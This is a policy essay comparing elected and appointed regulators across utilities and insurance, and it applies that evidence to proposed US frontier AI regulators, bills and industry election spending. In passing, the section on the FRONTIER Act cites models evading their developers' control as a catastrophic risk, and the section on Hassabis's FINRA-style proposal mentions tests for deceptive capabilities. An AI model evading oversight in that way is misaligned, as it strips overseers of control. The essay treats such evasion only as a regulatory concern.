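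Both incumbents on the ballot lost in Alabama's 2026 Republican primaries. One was Jeremy Oden, who had raised about $1.3 million over 12 years, roughly 80 percent of it from sources linked to utilities and fossil fuel companies. Television advertisements about guns and President Biden's climate policy had helped him survive a four-way primary in 2022 against opponents who promised cheaper bills, but this time he lost to a county sheriff. Jim Zeigler, who beat the other incumbent, opposed data centres and called himself an "AI watchman", according to *Alabama's Self-Proclaimed 'AI Watchman' Unseats Incumbent Public Service Commissioner* (Hedgepeth, 2026).

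The old commission became more demanding before it left. On election day it asked Alabama Power to stop charging customers for advertising, a practice that a new law will ban in 2029. The company spent more than $6 million on general advertising in 2025, or roughly $4 per customer, and may bill customers for half of such costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Power spent more than $6 million on ads last year* (2026).

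Later that month Alabama Power announced that it would cut its rates by $160 million for 2027, or about $100 per customer. The company attributed the cut to revenue from data centres, but a watchdog group credited a federal tax cut (Pillion, 2026, *Alabama Power Announces $160 Million Rate Decrease for 2027*). Pressure from voters may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Alabama's voters chose only two of the enlarged commission's seven members, so they gained less power than the primaries suggest. The outgoing governor appointed the other five, and a secretary of energy chosen by the new governor will set the agenda. The failed bill to end commission elections altogether had been a response to Georgia, and a Republican leader in the state senate described it as protection from the "environmental extremists" who had "captured" Georgia's commission.

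In Louisiana, the two Republicans in a runoff for one commission seat had both received substantial support from companies that the commission regulates, according to the Energy and Policy Institute (2026), a utility watchdog. In Besley and Coate's model, elections do not protect consumers if the industry controls the nominations. The Louisiana case was less extreme, because one of the two candidates, Stephanie Hilferty, campaigned on holding utilities accountable.

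### Salience and turnout

These races suggest that industry money helps candidates most when few people are paying attention. Oden won with it in 2022 and lost in 2026, and Tolbert lost despite having more outside money than the Democrats. Utility elections normally attract little notice. Joshua Basseches, who studies energy policy at Tulane University, told Floodlight that in a "vacuum of information", whoever has the most money gets their message out best.

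Commissioners do not usually lose their jobs over electricity rate increases. *Regulating in the Public Interest* (Zheng, Keogh and Zitelman, 2017) found no statistically significant relationship between large rate increases and how long commissioners stayed in office, using data from 2000 to 2015. An increase counted as large if it was unusual for the state's biggest private utility. Interviews with staff at six commissions that had been through a crisis suggested that customers' general unhappiness with a utility predicts departures better than rate increases do. But most states appoint their commissioners, and commissioners leave for many reasons, so the study cannot rule out that voters punish elected commissioners for rate increases.

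Recent increases have been large enough to break this pattern. Georgia's extra $43 a month comes to $516 a year. In the earlier example of Besley and Coate's model, siding with the industry could stop benefiting a party once it cost each voter about $67 a year. The comparison is rough, because part of Georgia's increase paid for fuel and for a nuclear plant that went far over budget, and not all of that was a favour to Georgia Power.

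Politicians who appoint regulators faced the same anger. In *These governors won the ratepayer revolt election. They ran on utility accountability*, Pomerantz (2026) reports that 36 states elected governors in 2026 and that many candidates promised to crack down on utilities' rate increases and profits. Pomerantz leads a utility watchdog, acknowledges viewing elections from that perspective, and does not argue that electricity decided them. But if governors now expect to lose votes over bills, their appointees also have a reason to be tough on utilities. The choice between electing and appointing regulators should then matter most in years when bills are not a major issue.

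Turnout makes Georgia's results harder to interpret. The commission races were the only statewide contests in 2025, and Republicans called the result a fluke because elections in Atlanta and other cities had drawn Democrats to the polls. The 2026 vote was a fairer test, with a full ballot and the same two candidates in Hubbard's race. Hubbard won again, which counts against the fluke theory, but Democrats swept Georgia's statewide offices that night, so many people may have voted for the party without thinking about electricity. Comparing Hubbard's share of the vote with those of other Democrats on the ballot would help separate votes about electricity from votes for the party.

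Alabama's primaries are better evidence that regulation itself mattered, because every candidate in them was a Republican.

Elections held at unusual times favour whoever is best at getting supporters to vote. In Georgia that was an environmental group with a popular message, but it could as easily be a utility with thousands of employees and contractors in the state.

### Lobbying the person who appoints

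When a governor appoints the commission, a company needs to persuade one person instead of an electorate. Private conversations about whom to appoint also leave fewer public records than campaign donations do.

In an extreme example from Ohio, the electric company FirstEnergy admitted in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had paid $4.3 million to a firm belonging to Sam Randazzo shortly before the governor appointed him chair of the state's utility commission. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died before a trial. Ohio has a nominating body for commissioners, but it did not prevent this.

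Governors also appoint people they know. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jared Heern of Brown University studied all 818 people who served on state utility commissions between 2000 and 2020 and found that 30 percent came from a governor's personal network. When the article appeared, two of the five members of California's commission were former senior energy advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom. Such commissioners may be capable and independent of the industry, but a utility that wins over the governor's office has probably partly won them over too.

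After New Mexico stopped electing commissioners, the appointed commission seems to have been more open to the governor's wishes than to the utility's. The elected commission had rejected an $8 billion takeover of the state's largest electric utility. The governor supported the deal, and the new appointees soon tried to reopen the case. One of them, Patrick O'Connell, had testified in favour of the takeover and stepped aside from the decision. The buyer eventually abandoned the takeover. But the appointees later gave the utility only about a quarter of the rate increase it wanted and ordered it to return some $115 million to customers, which the utility appealed.

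### Jobs before and after

Michael Peevey was president of Southern California Edison, one of California's largest electric companies, and later spent more than a decade leading the commission that regulates it. He stepped down in 2014 amid allegations that he was too close to another utility, Pacific Gas & Electric. A few months later the public learned that he had also held secret talks with Edison about how much its shareholders should pay for the early closure of a nuclear plant. Strict limits on private conversations in contested cases are meant to prevent such talks, but they are hard to enforce when the regulator and the company's managers are former colleagues.

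In Heern's data, a quarter of the 818 commissioners had worked for a utility or a fossil fuel company. Heern could trace what 473 of the 818 did after leaving office, and half of those went to the industries they had regulated or to related work such as consulting. That is at least 29 percent of all the commissioners, and the share could be much higher, depending on what the other 345 did.

Elected commissioners were less likely than appointed ones to have come from the industry. They also had less relevant experience. Only 26 percent had a background in regulation, compared with 45 percent of appointed commissioners. Many people who understand utilities work for them, so a state looking for that expertise will find many of its candidates in the industry.

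Elected officials come from the industry less often, but they do not necessarily join it less often after leaving office. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking State Insurance Commissioners* (2026) looked at the most recent former insurance commissioner in each state, the District of Columbia and five territories. Of these 56 people, 23 joined or rejoined the insurance industry, including as lobbyists, and only three went into consumer advocacy.

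Seven of the 23 came from the eleven states where voters choose the commissioner, and 14 came from the other 39, which is 64 percent of the elected commissioners and 36 percent of the appointed ones. With so few people, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Some of the elected commissioners also left office long ago and so had more time to find such jobs, and at least one went to a firm that advises insurance regulators. The figures do not show that election makes the revolving door worse, but they also do not support the idea that election reduces it.

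This result is to be expected, because insurers hire former commissioners for their knowledge and contacts, and elected commissioners can offer both.

The hope of a later industry job may affect regulators' decisions in office. A 2021 study by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, which the Revolving Door Project cites, found that 38 percent of recent insurance commissioners went on to work in the industry, and that they had been more lenient about insurers' finances than other commissioners. During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in these commissioners' states overstated their capital by up to 10 percent. This is more worrying than Grace and Phillips's finding that such commissioners allowed only slightly higher car insurance prices, because customers can compare prices but cannot easily check whether an insurer is solvent.

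### Advocates, terms and later jobs

If industry can influence regulators however they are chosen, other rules may protect consumers more than the method of selection does. Many states fund a consumer advocate, an office whose lawyers and economists argue for households in rate cases. A commission has to base its decision on the evidence before it, and without an advocate most of that evidence may come from the utility.

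Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared states in 2002, and did so again with Adam Fremeth in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (2014). Both studies found that commissions' decisions were more favourable to households in states with a consumer advocate. This fits Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's finding that utilities tend to get lower returns when the parties argue a case to the end. But states that create an advocate may already be inclined to be tough on utilities, and businesses may pay for some of households' gains through higher bills.

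An advocate can be worth its cost even if it achieves little. An office that cost $2.5 million a year would pay for itself by cutting the hypothetical utility's allowed return by half a percentage point. In a state with several utilities, a smaller cut would be enough.

Term length also affects how much commissioners fear complaints. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), Clare Leaver argues that even public-spirited officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet, because complaints draw attention to their mistakes. Suppose the invented utility's fuel becomes a cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper. A commission that opened a rate case could save customers $25 million a year, but the utility would object loudly. If the commission does nothing, few customers will know they are overpaying. A commissioner who soon needs a new term therefore has good reason not to open the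 case.

Leaver studied American utility commissions and found that those with longer terms reviewed rates more often and that the households they served had lower bills. Hagerman and Ratchford's 1978 study seems to conflict with this, since it linked longer terms to higher returns for utilities. One possible explanation is that costs were rising in the 1970s, so the complaints commissioners feared came from customers. Longer terms would then protect commissioners from whichever side was angrier. Neither study shows that term length matters more than selection, and Guerriero cites Leaver's as evidence that elections also help consumers.

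Regulators need staff and money to check companies' figures, and the Revolving Door Project considers most state insurance departments under-resourced. But more staff will not help if their superior does not want to know what they would find, as the drop in special examinations of insurers before elections suggests.

Limits on later employment address the revolving door directly, but the existing ones are weak. Twenty-nine states impose a cooling-off period on former insurance regulators. Most of these periods last less than two years and forbid only contact with the old agency, so a former commissioner can still advise insurers on how to deal with it. Florida's commissioner, David Altmaier, resigned at the end of 2022, days before the state's limit rose from two years to six. Within months, he had become a lobbyist and joined an insurer's board.

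A longer and broader ban would discourage some qualified people from taking the job, especially if most employers who want their skills are in the industry. A state could reduce this problem by paying commissioners during the ban. Two years' pay at $150,000 a year would cost $300,000 for each commissioner who leaves. An extra quarter of a percentage point on the hypothetical utility's return would cost its customers about four times that much every year.

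## Who would choose a frontier AI regulator under current proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three detailed bills to regulate frontier AI, and none would let voters choose the regulator. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The president appoints the secretary of commerce with the Senate's consent and can fire the secretary at will. Other proposals would give much of the work to a private body that AI companies fund. Three states already have frontier AI laws, and elected officials enforce parts of them.

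### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with several cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties would fall on developers that had revenue above $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, receive their reports of serious incidents and license private auditors. One line in the bill's definitions creates the post and has the secretary of commerce appoint the holder. The president nominates all the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing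 office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The new official would have no protection from removal. Whoever appoints a federal official can usually dismiss them, so the Under Secretary would depend on the secretary for the job, and the secretary depends on the president for theirs.

The office would also have little money of its own. It could charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than its normal salaries, but the July bill did neither. Unless Congress funded the office separately, the Under Secretary would have to hire staff and write several sets of rules within 180 days on almost no budget.

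The secretary alone would hold the strongest power, which is to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks without human oversight and models evading their developers' control. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but could ignore the advice.

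A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a full 90-day order. The limits on these orders protect companies from a hasty or vindictive secretary, but they don't address a secretary who sees a danger and decides not to act.

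Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge. That is a lower rank than under secretary, but senators could question the nominee at a public hearing and reject an unqualified one.

The revision also changed the bill's effect on the states. The July version, aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. They consider Trahan's bill the least prescriptive because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

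### The SAFE AI Act and other federal plans

The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a draft soon after. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

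Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require people to oversee their development. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

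The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months before a presidential election. A new AI regulator would then face its first difficult decisions at the point in the electoral cycle when insurance commissioners intervened less often.

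Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organisations would do the testing, as they would under Trahan's bill. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

Several other politicians have proposed federal regulators in less detail:

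- John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on AI development until a new cabinet department exists, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
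- A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
- Representative Ro Khanna has called for an independent agency.

Since *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot make such an agency independent of the president. The law professor Cass Sunstein accepts this but still favours a commission. Sunstein (2026), *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes that five members share the decisions, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. They could investigate companies, write rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is undecided on whether they should license models and whether the law should require AI companies to fund the commission.

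Sunstein suggests that the president could replace the missing legal protection with a public promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention. Custom alone long protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but presidents from both parties supported that custom, and one president's promise would not bind the next. The promise would also be weakest for major AI decisions, where it is most needed, because a president who wanted to fire a commissioner over one might think the bad publicity worth it.

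The White House already has considerable influence over frontier AI without any of these laws. Gadinis writes that Anthropic restricted its most capable model in April 2026 and widened access in July only after the federal government approved. A White House task force called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A new law could make the president's officials explain their decisions and defend them in court.

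The European Union's AI Office is also part of the executive. It belongs to the European Commission and is run by civil servants. National governments choose the Commission's members, and the elected European Parliament approves them. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The office is not independent of the Commission, but its staff have more job security than American political appointees.

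### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, meaning a private body that sets and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. It oversees American stockbrokers, who pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

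Companies would give Hassabis's body their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Gadinis, the body in the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official.

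Under FINRA's by-laws, brokerage firms elect seven of the governors on its board, three to represent large firms, three for small firms and one for mid-size firms. The board appoints most of the other governors, including the "public" governors, who are meant to protect the public and must outnumber those from the industry. A committee nominates the public governors. The SEC does not choose the board, but it must approve most of FINRA's rules and can remove a governor for serious misconduct.

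This system would work differently for AI. More than 3,000 brokerage firms share FINRA's seven elected seats, so no single firm can count on one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so seven seats could be enough for each to have a representative. Public governors would still have a majority, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses its focus on the public. The article also compares companies paying for their own evaluation to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would fund the writing of safety standards only with money from outside the industry.

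Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, object to letting the industry set standards at all. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, they asked for binding government standards with mandatory independent audits.

Giving public power to a private body also raises a legal problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, with the agreement of most miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later, the Court upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government agency made the decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a private company help run a telephone subsidy, again because a government agency had the final say.

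FINRA ran into this limit in November 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled that it probably could not expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so a ruling in its favour might have come too late. The court did not settle whether FINRA's leaders are federal officers. If they are, the Constitution would not allow brokers to elect them.

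This objection probably wouldn't apply to a private AI body that only tested models and published the results. The power to stop a company from releasing its main product would be closer to FINRA's power to expel a broker, so a government agency would probably have to review the body's decision before it took effect. Nearly every such agency now answers to the president, so the supervision that makes a private regulator lawful would restore much of the presidential control that its supporters hope to avoid.

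### Accounting boards and licensed auditors

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that a private body should write standards and auditors should check whether companies meet them. In his view, AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for, such as safety plans and internal review committees, but nobody independent confirms that the companies follow them. Microsoft's internal review, for example, has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019.

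His model is how international accounting standards are set. The accounting profession created a committee to write them in 1973, and for over 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 its successor became separate from the industry. The new body's full-time members gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use them.

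The American equivalent, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, shows how such a body can take industry money with less risk. The trustees of a private foundation appoint its members, and a 2002 law requires publicly traded companies to pay for it, much as most states require utilities to pay for the commissions that regulate them.

Accounting boards depend on government, however, because companies follow their standards mainly when the law requires it. For AI, Congress or an agency would still have to require companies to follow the standards, and someone would have to penalize violations. Accountants also had decades of practice behind them when they wrote their rules. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so an AI board would have to revise its standards much more often.

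The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead require each of the largest developers to hire a private auditor, called an "independent verification organization," licensed by the Under Secretary. The auditor would have full access to the company's records and staff, and would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent danger, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

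The government would license auditors, but the developer would choose one and pay for the audit. An auditor that wanted to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill would require auditors to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of any auditor that approved a model with inadequate safeguards. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on whether the auditors were independent in practice.

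People harmed by a model could sue its auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main threat to an auditor would therefore be losing its licence, which would depend on the Under Secretary being willing to revoke it. If only two or three firms could do the work, revoking one licence might leave too few auditors, which would make the threat less believable.

### Attorneys general who already enforce AI laws

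California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states elect their attorneys general, as do 40 others.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, divides the work similarly. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois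 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In California and New York, an appointed office gathers information and an elected attorney general decides whether to take a company to court. This makes the attorney general a kind of elected AI regulator, though a limited one who mostly acts after a company breaks a rule rather than approving models in advance. Attorneys general also handle consumer fraud, civil rights and much else, so voters judge them on many issues at once, almost as they do a governor. Many later run for governor. Among insurance commissioners, that ambition was associated with higher car insurance prices.

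The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given this role to any state attorney general who asked for it. These attorneys general would have received companies' incident reports and could have sued for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The bill would have stopped states from writing their own new rules but let their elected officials enforce the federal ones.

The president's appointees would still have had priority over the states. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. It could restart only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply, although it would have to do so publicly and in court.

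### Choosing citizens by lot

Some reformers want ordinary people to make decisions about AI without running for office. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans (*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, 2026). Members would represent the country's different groups, train for three months and then serve for two years.

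The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. AI companies and research organisations could submit proposals, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Companies would not have to use the chosen documents, but only models that followed one of them would qualify for federal contracts.

A council chosen by lot has no campaigns for companies to fund and no re-election to seek, but its members would still depend on whoever explained the subject to them. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the training, and CAISI would probably help select the material and would evaluate the constitutions. This could give officials who answer to the secretary of commerce influence over the council. The plan might also conflict with the Appointments Clause if the council's choices were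 binding. Having a federal official formally adopt the choices would reduce that risk, but the official could refuse to adopt them.

### The objection to unelected rule-makers

Some in the industry, as well as reformers, have objected to unelected officials making AI policy. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, criticised California's privacy agency for drafting rules on AI and automated decisions in Capitol Weekly's *The future of AI shouldn’t be handed off to an unelected body*. He argued that the agency's five appointed board members had no mandate for such major decisions, had fewer resources than the legislature and heard from too few experts. The board had scheduled only five meetings that year.

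Californians created the agency by passing a ballot measure in 2020, which weakens the argument about mandate. Businesses may also prefer the legislature because passing a law is harder than adopting a rule. Leroe-Muñoz wanted the governor and legislature to decide AI policy, which would leave it bundled with every other issue in their elections. He did not ask for an elected AI regulator.

The table compares the main designs. For the two private bodies, it assumes that they would copy the organisations on which they are modelled.

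| Design | Who chooses the leaders | Who can remove them | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce | Write rules and license auditors; only the secretary could suspend a model |
| Trahan's revision | President, with Senate approval | President | Oversee private testing of models |
| SAFE AI Act (secretary of commerce) | President, with Senate approval | President | Block a model's release |
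| Sunstein's commission | President, with Senate approval | President, despite any promise | Write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders |
| Hassabis's standards body | AI companies and the board itself | Supervising agency, for misconduct | Test models before release |
| Gadinis's standards board | Trustees of a foundation, subject to a government veto | Trustees | Write standards for auditors to check |
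| California's SB 53 (attorney general) | Voters | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | Sue companies that break the law |

No bill in Congress and no prominent proposal would have voters elect an official specifically to regulate AI. Electing a federal regulator would require a constitutional amendment, but a state could create an elected AI post under its own constitution, as eleven have done for insurance. The nearest equivalents are elected utility commissioners, who help decide how data centres get electricity and who pays for it. Even Jim Zeigler, Alabama's "AI watchman", was running for a post with no authority over what an AI model can do.

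## What the evidence implies for a frontier AI regulator

Researchers cannot yet compare elected and appointed AI regulators, so any prediction about them has to draw on findings from utilities, insurance and courts. Some of those findings apply to AI much better than others.

The evidence on electricity prices applies least to a frontier AI regulator. Elected utility commissioners probably held bills down because voters see a bill every month and notice when it goes up. A frontier AI regulator would mostly judge rare, severe harms, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Lower electricity bills are therefore little reason to expect an elected AI regulator to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

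Closing a failing insurer is a closer match, because it too is unpopular and prevents a loss that voters never see. But insurance commissioners have detailed accounts and a legal formula for how much capital is too little, while AI regulators have neither. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that test results for AI models carry unreported uncertainty, and that a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. Guaranty funds also limit the damage when an insurer fails, and nothing similar exists for AI.

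Another difference is that judges and utility commissioners explain their decisions using mostly public evidence, while a test showing how a model could attack a power grid might be a national secret. Voters, journalists and rival candidates could not then check whether the regulator had interpreted the test correctly.

### Maskin and Tirole's three conditions

Maskin and Tirole conclude that shielding officials from elections works best when voters know little about the right choice, when finding out is difficult, and when the results of a decision appear late.

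Voters can hardly know whether a particular model would help an amateur make a pathogen. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians say they often lack the information to decide ballot measures, so they look at who supports a measure and tend to vote no when in doubt. Data centres are a more familiar issue. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Maskin and Tirole expect voters to do better on familiar questions, including those about basic values, so the case for shielding decisions from voters is much weaker for data centres than for dangerous capabilities.

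The model also assumes that officials know the right answer, which an AI regulator often would not. Suppose tests of dangerous models are right 65 percent of the time, and one official in five works against the public by doing the opposite of what the tests indicate. A shielded official would then be right 59 percent of the time, slightly less often than voters who are right 60 percent. Shielding experts therefore makes sense only if their tests are accurate enough.

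Good tests are expensive, so the second condition holds. Few people can test frontier models well, and most of them work for private companies. Outside evaluators usually see a model only if its developer agrees, often under a non-disclosure agreement that covers a single release. An elected official might also avoid paying for tests that could produce unwelcome results, much as insurance commissioners ordered fewer special examinations before elections.

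Results would often come late too, though the delay depends on the decision. If the regulator wrongly approves a model, a cyberattack might reveal the mistake within weeks, or nothing might happen for years. If the regulator rightly blocks one, voters may never learn that it was right, because the disaster does not happen. Maskin and Tirole assume that voters are equally likely to learn the truth about either choice, so they probably understate how much an election would discourage a regulator from blocking a popular AI model. Everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving children bad advice, come to light sooner, so an elected official is better suited to handle them.

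### Salience and widely spread costs

The strongest argument for electing an AI regulator comes from Stigler. Suppose releasing an AI model carries a one in a thousand chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected cost is $100 million, or about 30 cents per American, while the developer may earn far more from an early release. Voters will not choose a president over a cost that small, so electing the regulator separately does better in Besley and Coate's model.

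A separate election helps only if voters pay attention to it, and many now would. A CNN poll in September 2026 found that more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres also helped shape important races that November.

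However, when voters care about AI, the politicians who appoint the regulator also have a reason to listen to them, as with electricity bills. Much of the public anger about AI is about electricity, land and jobs, so a candidate could win by opposing data centres while knowing nothing about model testing.

### What AI companies spent on the 2026 elections

An elected AI regulator would face an industry that already spends heavily on elections. By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

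The day after the election, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs had spent $79 million of what they had raised on 68 House and Senate seats. Rouhandeh's lower total of $29 million covers only direct spending by pro-AI groups, while the higher total of $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes the cryptocurrency industry.

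The industry can easily afford this. Campaign Legal Center reports that by some measures American AI revenue has already passed $100 billion this year. At that rate, the industry takes in $79 million in about seven hours.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

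| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican); $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
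| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Micah Lasher, who won that primary, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's $8.1 million may have kept Bores out of the seat without changing how its holder will vote. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

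White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers. Those losses may reflect a bad year for Republicans in general rather than money that had no effect. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) tracked $3.2 billion of outside spending in decided general election races and found that only 44 percent of it had backed the winner. For SLF PAC, one of the largest Republican groups, the share was 3 percent. A fair test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with similar Republicans who were not.

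The races were not really votes on AI policy either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One AI-funded advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The industry would find it harder to avoid AI policy in a race for AI regulator, but it could still appeal to party loyalty, as Jeremy Oden did with advertisements about guns in Alabama's utility race.

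A race for regulator could also attract far more money than a race for Congress, because the winner alone might decide whether a company could sell its main product. The two networks spent between $21 million and $23 million on Bores, depending on the count. Outside groups spent a little over $5 million on both Georgia utility seats in 2026. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the prospect of facing that money could influence candidates before the group spends any.

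### Lobbying and later jobs

Appointing the regulator would shift the industry's efforts from influencing voters to influencing officials. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Together they spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter alone (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Larger companies spend more, with Meta spending $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's industry-wide rise in lobbying spending to the prospect of regulation.

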